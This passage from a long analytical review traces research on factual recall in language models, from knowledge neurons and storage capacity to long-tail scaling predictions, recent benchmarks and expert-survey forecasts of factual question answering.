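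Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers a model needs to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". To exclude layers, they replaced Merkel's vectors in them with those from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it could do without those layers. Over 2,000 facts in each of two 8-billion-parameter models, one model needed about six layers on average and the other eight, and these layers were often not adjacent. For about 80% of the facts, a second set of layers also worked. The researchers call the view that specific feed-forward layers store facts "simplistic and misleading", but acknowledge that a model may never use the second set in normal operation.

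Evidence about single neurons is mixed as well. Research in 2021 identified "knowledge neurons" in BERT that seemed to store particular facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the same method to a GPT-style model, and the method picked out many of the same neurons for nearly all of the 20 prompts tested. Switching off the top 20 neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 points, which is hard to explain if those neurons stored the answer. But *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons that respond to one person or thing, even under other names and misspellings. The evidence was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other six models.

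This dispute matters a great deal to people correcting a model's facts but less to forecasters, because under any of these accounts a transformer can link a name to a property. Before LAMA, researchers could have worked that out from the transformer's design, but not which links training would create or how many.

### How facts build up during pre-training

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked a model as it learned new facts. They wrote 120 passages about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the training text of OLMo, a model with published intermediate versions. In the main experiments, the model saw each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each time, the log probability the model assigned to the correct words jumped, then partly fell as training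 continued on other text.

Recall of a fact therefore builds up only if the fact reappears in training before the last gain has faded, which the researchers suggest is why models recall rare facts poorly. Exact repeats produced larger jumps than paraphrases but faster forgetting, so the two ended up at about the same level. The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one, but no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion. More training therefore had not made the model learn facts faster. It probably helped by exposing the model to more facts, more often.

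Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's and found that learning happens in three phases. A model first learns which answers are common, such as which cities appear most often. It then stops improving for a while, with almost no knowledge of individuals, before it starts to learn who was born where. The pause lengthens almost in proportion to the number of people in the biographies.

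During the pause, the model develops the attention patterns that connect a question about a person to that person's name. When the researchers gave a new model the patterns of a fully trained one, the pause disappeared. The pause was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, as they do on the web. A forecaster who tested recall during the pause would see a score near zero and no improvement, even though the ability was about to appear.

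As soon as the models began to recall facts about individuals, they also made overconfident predictions about people who were not in their training data. Fine-tuning the models on new people quickly damaged what they had stored about the old ones.

### Capacity in bits per parameter

A different approach is to ask how much a model could store at most. The unit is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Picking one city out of 200 takes

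$$\log_2 200\approx 7.6\text{ bits}$$

Someone who has narrowed the city down to two equally likely options has 6.6 bits of information and lacks one more. By this measure, one person's attributes in the biographies total 47.6 bits.

In their 2024 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million people. They used the probabilities that the models gave to names and attributes to calculate how many bits the models had stored. When a model saw each fact 1,000 times, the maximum was about 2 bits per parameter, whatever the model's shape, and it never exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the maximum was about 1. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training made no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the maximum to 0.7.

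BERT's larger version has 340 million parameters. At 2 bits each, it could hold

$$\frac{340{,}000{,}000\times 2}{7.6}\approx 89\text{ million}$$

birth cities, if it stored nothing else, not even people's names or English grammar.

Later estimates vary. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise BERT's maximum to 160 million cities. But Morris and colleagues trained their models on random token strings and counted everything that made those strings more predictable. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, although their models also had to learn the surrounding sentences. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured the small sets of extra parameters often added to a model for fine-tuning. It reports 2.0 bits per parameter for one such set and describes its estimates as lower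 bounds, partly because training was short.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the idea that capacity rises in proportion to size. They trained one-layer models on random triples, showing each one up to 40,000 times, and looked for the smallest model that could memorize them all. The number of facts a model could memorize grew exponentially with its width, the length of its internal vectors. They think earlier studies found slower growth because those models trained too briefly and with poorly chosen settings. However, their comparison uses width and leaves out the table of word vectors, which grew as they added facts. Every parameter takes up a fixed number of bits, so total capacity can't keep growing exponentially once the whole model is counted. Their largest set also had only 49,920 facts.

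### Why capacity does not predict recall

BERT had far more storage capacity than it needed for the facts in LAMA. If each of the test's 34,039 Wikidata facts took as many bits as a birth city, they would fill about 0.04% of the 680 million bits in the example above. BERT still got only about a third of them right, so the storage limit that Guu and colleagues cited in favor of retrieval can't by itself explain BERT's errors.

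One reason is that facts compete with everything else in the training text. In another of Allen-Zhu and Li's 2024 experiments, seven-eighths of the training text was useless. The amount of useful knowledge the models stored fell by a factor of 20, even though they still saw each useful fact 100 times. Putting a special marker, similar to a website's name, in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. A forecaster who knew the model's size and the number of exposures, but not whether the text had the marker, could therefore have misjudged the amount stored by a factor of ten.

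A model may also store facts that it cannot recall when asked. Models that read each biography in only one wording stored close to 2 bits per parameter, about as much as models that read varied versions. Yet in the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning recovered almost none of the knowledge learned from a single wording. Accuracy on questions could be close to zero for those models and close to 100% for models that read varied versions.

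In 2018, nobody had even the estimate of 2 bits per parameter. The only firm limit was the memory each parameter took up, typically 32 bits. BERT could therefore have stored the birth cities of anywhere from zero to 1.4 billion people, so almost any LAMA score would have been consistent with that limit.

Measured scores are a better basis for prediction than the capacity limit of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites that range as a reason to expect larger models to know more facts, but uses scores on 1,400 factual questions to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The conversion from score to size is based on 93 models of known size. The true size can still differ from the estimate by a factor of about three.

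## Rare facts and the predicted limit of scale

By 2020, the scores of T5 and GPT-3 had shown that larger models answer more factual questions correctly. In late 2022, two groups of researchers examined which questions the larger models were getting right. Both found that accuracy depended heavily on how widely known a fact was, and both predicted that no model of realistic size would do well on rare facts. One group estimated how many parameters a model would need to do well on them. Models have grown a great deal since then, so we can compare both predictions with later results.

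### Counting the documents behind an answer

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, related a model's accuracy on a question to the number of relevant documents in its training text. Two of the colleagues, Adam Roberts and Colin Raffel, had run the closed-book experiments with T5. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document is relevant if it mentions both Dante and Florence. Kandpal's team found such documents by running an entity-linking program over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

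The count is rough because a document can mention both names without stating the fact. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information.

They then tested several families of models, including BLOOM, an open family with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

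Human results suggest that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, both versions did badly, so the deletion made little difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that repetition causes recall of common facts, but weaker evidence about rare ones.

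### A quintillion parameters

To forecast the effect of size, Kandpal and colleagues took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and fitted a straight line to BLOOM's accuracy *A* against the logarithm of the number of parameters *N*:

$$A=a+b\log_{10}N$$

The line fitted very well (*R*² = 0.98). The paper extended it to the accuracy of people and of a strong fine-tuned system, and concluded that matching either would take "a BLOOM model with over $10^{18}$ (one quintillion) parameters". But its introduction gives one quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters as an example of the size needed for "competitive" accuracy on such questions.

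This method can easily produce size estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. Suppose a model with 176 billion parameters scores 20% and the target is 60% (these scores are made up). If each tenfold increase in size adds 6 points, the model needs 6.7 such increases, which brings it to about 10¹⁸ parameters. If each adds 11 points, it needs 3.6, which brings it to about 10¹⁵. According to an appendix to the paper, the required size varies with the model family and the question set.

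The extrapolation also went far beyond the data. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, while a model with a quintillion parameters would be nearly six million times the size of the largest. The target was demanding too, because the people and the fine-tuned system could consult text, while BLOOM had to answer from memory.

Kandpal and colleagues did not expect more training data to solve the problem either. They estimated that about five times as much text would usually bring only small gains. They also thought more varied sources would not help much, because the large text collections they examined mostly covered the same facts. They concluded that "simply scaling up model and dataset size will likely be insufficient".

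### PopQA and the flat line

A month later, Alex Mallen, Akari Asai and colleagues made a similar prediction in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by inserting Wikidata triples into templates such as "Who was the director of [subject]?", with one template for each of 16 relations. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, which is much easier than counting documents and also works for models whose training data is secret.

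Ten models were tested without fine-tuning. Overall, the GPT-Neo model with 20 billion parameters scored 25% and GPT-3 scored 35%. Accuracy rose clearly with model size for subjects with more than about 10,000 monthly views, but barely changed for the least popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, the 20-billion one 16%, and GPT-3 19%.

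Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. A name can suggest the country, as with BERT and the French actors, and "red" is a good guess for a color. But the comparison may understate the benefit of size, because GPT-3 received no solved examples, to save money, while the GPT-Neo models received 15.

Mallen and colleagues wrote that scaling lowers the popularity threshold above which models reliably memorize facts about a subject. But they added that scaling "is not projected to move the threshold far into the long tail", at least for "practical model scales". They did not say which sizes they considered practical.

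Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models improved steadily on rare facts, but too slowly to be useful, whereas Mallen and colleagues saw almost no gains. One likely reason for the difference is that PopQA's rare subjects are rarer than those in Natural Questions. Mallen and colleagues found that popular subjects dominate Natural Questions, while the part of PopQA that researchers often use to test rare facts covers 1,399 subjects with fewer than 100 Wikipedia views a week, according to *KARLA* (2026).

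The PopQA pattern has held up in small models. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that increasing their size helps mainly with pairs of names that often appear together in the training text. Researchers still cite the 2022 results as a description of current models. *RPDR* (February 2026) cites Kandpal and colleagues as showing that "even scaled-up LLMs still struggle to memorize long-tail knowledge", although the largest model they tested had about 176 billion parameters.

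### Rare facts in much larger models

The best evidence on what happened at larger sizes comes from Li, who used factual questions mainly to estimate the size of models whose parameter counts are undisclosed. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity by testing them on six models of increasing ability. Tier 3, for example, contains questions that a model with 32 billion parameters answered correctly but one with 7.6 billion did not. Li then measured how accuracy in each tier rose with size across 93 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

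| Tier | Weakest of the six models to answer correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size secret) | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | 2.2 |

The average gain is 15.9 points, but the gain within a tier depends on where the models are on an S-shaped curve. For facts of a given obscurity, accuracy stays low while models are small, climbs steeply over a range of sizes, and then levels off. A researcher who tests only models below that range will see a nearly flat line, as Mallen and colleagues did, and will greatly overestimate the size needed by extending it.

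Part of this pattern follows from the method, because Li used models' answers to define the tiers. But some models that were not used to sort the questions also do well on obscure ones. GPT-5 scored 43.9% on tier 6 and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. The best models still score only about 22 to 28% on tier 7, and Li attributes part of those scores to lucky guesses.

Model size seems to account for most of the progress. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled hardly more facts than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer models usually train on more text, so this result fits Kandpal and colleagues' expectation that extra data would add little. It also supports their finding that recall rises with the logarithm of model size.

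### Facts that models store but fail to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) question whether the models' remaining errors on rare facts come from failing to store them. They separate encoding from recall by testing each fact with and without the text it appears in. One fact comes from the opening of the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by three former members of another group and the bassist Bobby Paterson.

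To test encoding, they give the model the article's text up to the word "bassist" and have it continue. In a second version, a question about the bassist's name replaces the unfinished sentence. To test recall, they remove the text and ask four questions. Two are direct questions about the bassist's name in different words, and two are reverse questions about which band Paterson formed. The model answers each question eight times, and its grade *g* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. The definitions are

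$$\text{encoded: } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for at least one encoding task}$$

$$\text{known: } g(q)>0.5 \text{ for all four recall questions}$$

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts. The table shows the percentage that each model encoded and knew. Reasoning here means writing out intermediate text before answering, and the last column counts facts that the model knew either with or without reasoning.

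| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.5 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Larger models encode far more rare facts, and the strongest already encode nearly all of them. Most of the strongest models' errors are on facts they can complete in context but fail to produce when asked, so Calderon and colleagues describe recall as the bottleneck.

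However, the definitions make the gap look larger. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks, with about 100 words of help, but it counts as recalling the fact only if it answers all four recall questions correctly without that help. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when only the direct questions counted, and 74% when only the reverse ones did.

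A model may also be unable to use a fact it has encoded. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on only one biography of each invented person. Those models would have passed this kind of encoding test, yet they failed most questions even after fine-tuning. More varied training text solved the problem, so recall failures can also come from pre-training.

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their sample with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Popularity still has a large effect in this model, mostly on recall.

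These facts are probably not as rare as PopQA's hardest ones. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that were "likely encoded", so that they could measure encoding in small models too. They took them from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which other websites often copy, and dropped a fact if a web search turned up several possible answers. PopQA's triples can concern details that an article mentions only in passing. The subjects of WikiProfile's least-viewed pages may be as obscure as many in PopQA, but an obscure subject's most prominent facts are easier to learn than its minor ones. The 95% figure therefore applies to what Calderon and colleagues call "relatively prominent facts".

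### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

If models store facts that they fail to recall, better elicitation should improve scores without making the models larger, and reasoning does this. Models trained to reason used it to recover 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but otherwise failed to recall. They recovered at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Recall improved most for rare facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least-viewed pages and 11.3 points for the most-viewed ones.

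Researchers have also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a question several times and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for correct answers and did not let them reason first. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. The table shows accuracy in percent. SimpleQA is a set of difficult short factual questions from 2024.

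| Test | Training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | OLMo 2, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | none | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| | fine-tuning | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 |
| | reinforcement learning | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 |
| PopQA | none | 23.5 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| | fine-tuning | 29.5 | 25.7 | 22.1 |
| | reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | none | 5.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
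| | fine-tuning | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| | reinforcement learning | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

To find out where the gains came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from the model before reinforcement learning. Among questions the model had at first got wrong, reinforcement learning fixed about 84% of those with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and 6 to 13% of those with none. With 256 attempts per question, the original model could usually reach the same facts. Reinforcement learning had mostly turned answers the model already gave occasionally into its first choice.

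On PopQA, the gain from ordinary fine-tuning was at least 70% as large as the gain from reinforcement learning. PopQA has only 16 templates, so a model can learn the common answers for each relation from the training questions, as the LAMA prompts did. Some of the PopQA improvement may therefore be better guessing. This explanation works less well for Natural Questions, where the questions vary more and fine-tuning helped little.

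*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) tested another form of reinforcement learning, in which rewards depend on checks against a collection of text. Across six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of 7.0 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA and 12.3 on the most popular quarter. Even the smaller gain exceeds the 4 points that separated GPT-3 from a 6-billion-parameter model on roughly the same rare questions in 2022.

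Results on SimpleQA show the limits of elicitation in small models. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an open model with 20 billion parameters to reason about trivia questions. The model's score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, and the SimpleQA gain was not statistically significant. Reinforcement learning has few correct answers to reward when a model almost never produces one.

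### When sources disagree

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) gave a less favorable picture of how completely models remember facts. Its test, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. For example, one web page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. Recall is complete if a model reports both accounts, partial if it reports only one, and failed if it reports neither or adds a wrong answer.

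Kimi K3, an open model from China, did best of the 32 models. It recalled the full answer to 52.4% of the questions and part of the answer to 45.3%, and it failed on 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did almost as well. Pan and colleagues emphasize the partial answers, which they consider a sign that models retain the dominant account and lose the other.

The 2.4% matters more, though, as evidence about the limit predicted in 2022. The questions come from web pages that a standard quality filter would have removed from training data, and the strongest models could nearly always recall at least one account. The failure rate also fell with size, from 81.4% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion in the Qwen3.5 family.

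The low failure rates are limited evidence because a model gets partial credit for either of two answers, and because a fact on a low-quality page is not necessarily rare. Mother Teresa's birth date, for example, is on thousands of pages. The researchers also kept only questions whose two answers they could confirm in independent sources such as Wikipedia, which probably removed the most obscure facts.

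Partial recall can occur even when a model has retained both accounts. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which reasoning led a model to treat one account as the consensus and leave out the other. In GPT-5.6 Sol, however, reasoning raised complete recall by 14 points, to 45.0%. Models were also more likely to give both accounts when more documents supported the less common one. The researchers had to count documents in a public collection because most developers do not disclose their training text.

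### Wrong answers and refusals

A closed-book score alone doesn't show how often a model misinforms people, because a model can also decline to answer. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives separate rates for wrong answers and declined answers on a set of rare factual questions. The results are from September 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

| Model and reasoning setting | Correct, % | Wrong, % | No answer, % |
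|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high | 84.0 | 14.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 64.1 | 14.7 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 64.7 | 26.3 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 24.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 41.0 | 56.4 | 2.6 |

At the medium setting, GPT-5 mini gave wrong answers no more often than GPT-5, even though it gave far fewer correct ones, because it declined to answer a fifth of the questions. The percentages imply that there were only about 39 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

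Refusals also make newer results harder to interpret. Across all seven of Li's tiers, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%, but Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8. Li thinks the newer version refuses more often and has not necessarily lost knowledge, because refusals and wrong answers both score zero.

All these tests cover only the facts someone thought to ask about. In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski (*Beyond Questions*) instead gave 20 models the names of random Wikipedia subjects and asked them to list every fact they could. Commercial models did best, but several open ones came close. Requiring a standard format made the answers more accurate but less complete. The main prompt suggested that 5 or 10 facts might be enough for a less popular subject, while the reference collection averaged 110 per subject. A model may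 therefore be able to recall facts that it left out of its answer.

### How the two predictions held up

The claim that scaling would not move the threshold "far into the long tail" now looks wrong, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Models with a trillion or more parameters are practical enough for everyday use, and they answer many questions that models with 235 billion could not. Gemini 3 Pro encodes nearly all the facts from WikiProfile's least-viewed pages and, with reasoning, can recall more than 80% of those it encodes. Scale may not explain all of the improvement, since developers have also changed how they train models after pre-training.

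The exact result from 2022 is harder to overturn, because the PopQA scores reported by Yang and colleagues and in *Beyond Math and Code* come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Mallen and colleagues had already tested larger ones. Running the 4,000 least popular questions on a current frontier model would settle the matter at little cost.

Kandpal and colleagues' forecast of a quadrillion or a quintillion parameters is probably far too high. Li's largest estimate for any model of undisclosed size is 5.3 trillion parameters, and even its upper bound, about 17 trillion, is less than a fiftieth of a quadrillion. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, GPT-5.2 answered 58.1% of Natural Questions from memory, close to the 60.4% that Atlas scored when it could search all of Wikipedia. However, Ma and Hewitt scored answers more leniently, and their figure covers the whole test, while the forecast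 was only about questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Nobody outside OpenAI can count those documents in GPT-5.2's training text.

Language models have recalled rare facts less reliably than common ones through every change of model and method. Even in the strongest models, reasoning narrows the gap without closing it. A small model is still a poor source of rare facts unless it can look them up, which both 2022 papers recommended.

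How close models are to a limit depends on what a test counts as rare. PopQA defines rarity by page views, Kandpal and colleagues defined it by document counts, and ElephantBench uses pages that a filter would discard. Li's tier 7 consists of questions that a leading model had already missed, and this selection largely guarantees low scores, however much models know.

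## What experts and forecasters predicted about factual question answering

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, started a series of surveys that asked AI researchers when AI would reach certain milestones. One milestone was answering simple factual questions better than an expert, and the median answer in the 2016 survey was 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people who later scored the survey counted the milestone as reached. The skeptics who wrote about language models between 2016 and 2019 gave no dates that anyone could check.

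Researchers in 2016 were asked about a machine that looks up its answers on the internet, not one that recalls them, though their forecast seems to match the arrival of factual recall almost to the year. The 2022 forecast for the same question was much worse.

### A milestone for machines that search

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. Each respondent saw four milestones chosen at random from a list of 32.

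The factoid milestone requires AI to answer any "easily Googleable" factoid question better than "an expert on the relevant topic (with internet access)", and to do so "having found the answers on the internet". The examples are the name of the poison in oleander plants and the number of lizard species in Great Britain. A second milestone sets the same conditions for open-ended factual questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when someone turns on the microwave.

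Both milestones describe open-book question answering, so a respondent could expect AI to reach them by 2021 and still believe that storing facts in a model's parameters was hopeless. The forecasts were about successors to systems like DrQA, which in 2017 answered fewer than 30% of SQuAD questions correctly when it had to search all of Wikipedia for the answers. Expecting those successors to overtake experts by 2021 was fairly bold.

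A third milestone, which comes closer to testing recall, requires good answers to factual questions that have no definite correct answer, such as what causes the demographic transition. Its wording leaves open whether the machine may use the internet. None of the 32 milestones requires a machine to produce facts from memory alone, so the surveys can't show whether researchers expected closed-book question answering.

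### The same question asked in two ways

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the answers in more detail. One group of respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90% chance of being feasible, while the other gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

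In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, Scott Alexander compared the first group's medians with those from a 2022 repeat of the survey. The table adds the second group's answers and the combined forecast from 2016.

| Milestone | Respondents in 2016 | 2016: year with a 50% chance | 2016: chance by 2026 | 2016: both groups combined | 2022: year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
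| Factoid questions | 46 | 2021 | 50% | 2023 | 2026.5 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 38 | 2026 | 50% | 2026 | 2027 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 47 | 2026 | 40% | 2026 | 2032 |

Alexander dates all three achievements to 2022. By that standard, the 2016 forecast for factoid questions was a year too early and the other two were four years too late.

The factoid forecast depends heavily on how the survey asked the question. Respondents asked for years gave 2021 for a 50% chance and 2026 for a 90% chance. Those asked for probabilities gave only a 50% chance by 2026. Each group had only about 23 people, so some of this gap may be luck. AI Impacts reports that asking for probabilities led to later forecasts on most tasks. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, found a weaker pattern in a sample of ten tasks, where asking for probabilities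 led to later forecasts on five, the same forecasts on three and earlier forecasts on two.

To combine the groups, Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. The curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) gives person *i*'s probability that the milestone will be feasible within *t* years. They then averaged the curves:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

For factoid questions, the researchers' average forecast reaches 50% after 7.2 years, or in 2023. Depending on the 2016 figure used, the researchers were a year too early, a year too late or four years too late.

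The 2022 forecasts look much worse. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* ran from June to August 2022 and included about 740 researchers, only 45 of whom had also responded in 2016. Respondents expected to wait 4.5 years for the factoid milestone, 5 for open-ended questions and 10 for questions with no definite answer. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed.

### Whether ChatGPT met the milestones

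Alexander graded the milestones with the help of three unnamed judges and acknowledges that such grading is hard and subjective. He shortens the factoid milestone to answering easily Googleable questions better than an expert, which leaves out the condition that the machine find its answers online. ChatGPT could not search the web at its release and answered from its parameters, so on a literal reading it did not meet the milestone.

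Two other parts of the milestone's wording count against ChatGPT. The milestone covers "any" easily searchable question, and ChatGPT sometimes made up facts. The comparison is also with an expert who has internet access and would rarely get such a question wrong, so a machine has little room to do better. Alexander does not report any test that compared ChatGPT with experts on these questions.

The best argument for the 2022 date is the definition of "feasible". Retrieval-augmented models had existed since 2020, and a lab that had both ChatGPT and a search engine could plausibly have combined them within a year. It is less clear whether the result would have beaten experts. A strict judge might have chosen a date a few years later, when assistants could search the web and reliably report what they found. That date would make the 2022 forecast of 2026.5 much more accurate and the 2016 forecast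 of 2021 less accurate.

Scorers disagreed about other milestones too. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) count the Atari video game milestone as achieved in March 2020, while Alexander lists it as unmet in 2023. Zhang and colleagues count two of the 2016 milestones as achieved by the start of 2022, while Alexander's dates imply four, and only poker is on both lists. Alexander also dates speech transcription to 2022 in one table but marks it as not yet achieved in another.

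Poker is therefore better evidence against the 2022 respondents. The AI system Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, and all three judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Three years later, the median respondent expected AI to reach that milestone in 2027. Alexander also found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to master tasks and the actual order.

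Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts separately and judged that AI had met all three question-answering milestones by February 2023. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_j-o_j)^2$$

The researchers scored 0.19 over the 32 milestones, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Their score would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away (0.26) or 1.5 times as close (0.27), so they had no strong overall bias toward optimism or pessimism in 2016.

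The survey's respondents did worse on question answering than they did overall. Levermore scored their forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, rounding each probability down to the nearest one they had given. That was 50% for factoid questions, a squared error of (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and 10% for each of the other two question-answering milestones, a squared error of 0.81 each. The average for the three is 0.62, about three times the overall score. Rounding down exaggerates the error on the latter two, because the true forecast was a little above 10%, but respondents clearly underestimated progress on both if ChatGPT met them.

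### The surveys of 2019 and 2023

Zhang and colleagues' survey provides no meaningful 2019 forecast for factoid questions. It opened in September 2019, the month in which Petroni and colleagues published LAMA and the first measurements of factual recall appeared. The 18 milestones that Zhang and colleagues kept from 2016 for their main sample did not include factoid questions. They also asked the original respondents again about the milestones each had seen in 2016, but only 41 gave usable milestone forecasts, with fewer than ten for any one milestone.

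Progress in language models may still have changed some minds. The main sample expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, whereas the 2016 respondents had said 2059. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances like BERT may explain the change. Forecasts for 13 of the 18 milestones moved earlier, even though the new survey required a lab to have achieved the task and made the result public, a stricter condition than being able to do it. The differences between the two samples were statistically significant on one test but not on another.

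None of these surveys was open between March 2020 and June 2022, the period in which GPT-3 and RAG appeared. In June 2022, Zhang and colleagues wrote that AI might already be able to meet the factoid milestone, but that to their knowledge nobody had tested recent language models on it.

The October 2023 survey did include the milestone and kept the internet condition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses. About 250 people gave estimates for each task, more than five times as many as answered the factoid question in 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) puts the response rate at 15%.

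By then, respondents had been able to use ChatGPT for almost a year. Compared with 2022, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 original tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. None of the three question-answering milestones was among the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. Respondents who thought AI had already reached a milestone could answer zero years, as Alexander says a few did in 2022. But the fitted curves start at the date of the survey, so the combined forecast could never give a date before the survey.

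### Forecasts of MMLU scores

Forecasting a test score avoids most of these disputes because nobody has to decide what "better than an expert" means. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the MMLU forecasts mentioned earlier. The forecasters predicted that the best score in June 2022 would be 57.1%, but it was 67.5%.

This is closer to a forecast of parametric knowledge than anything in the expert surveys. The 67.5% was the score of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had no documents to search. To see how large the error was, suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its score *s* is *k* plus a quarter of the rest, so

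$$k=\frac{s-0.25}{0.75}$$

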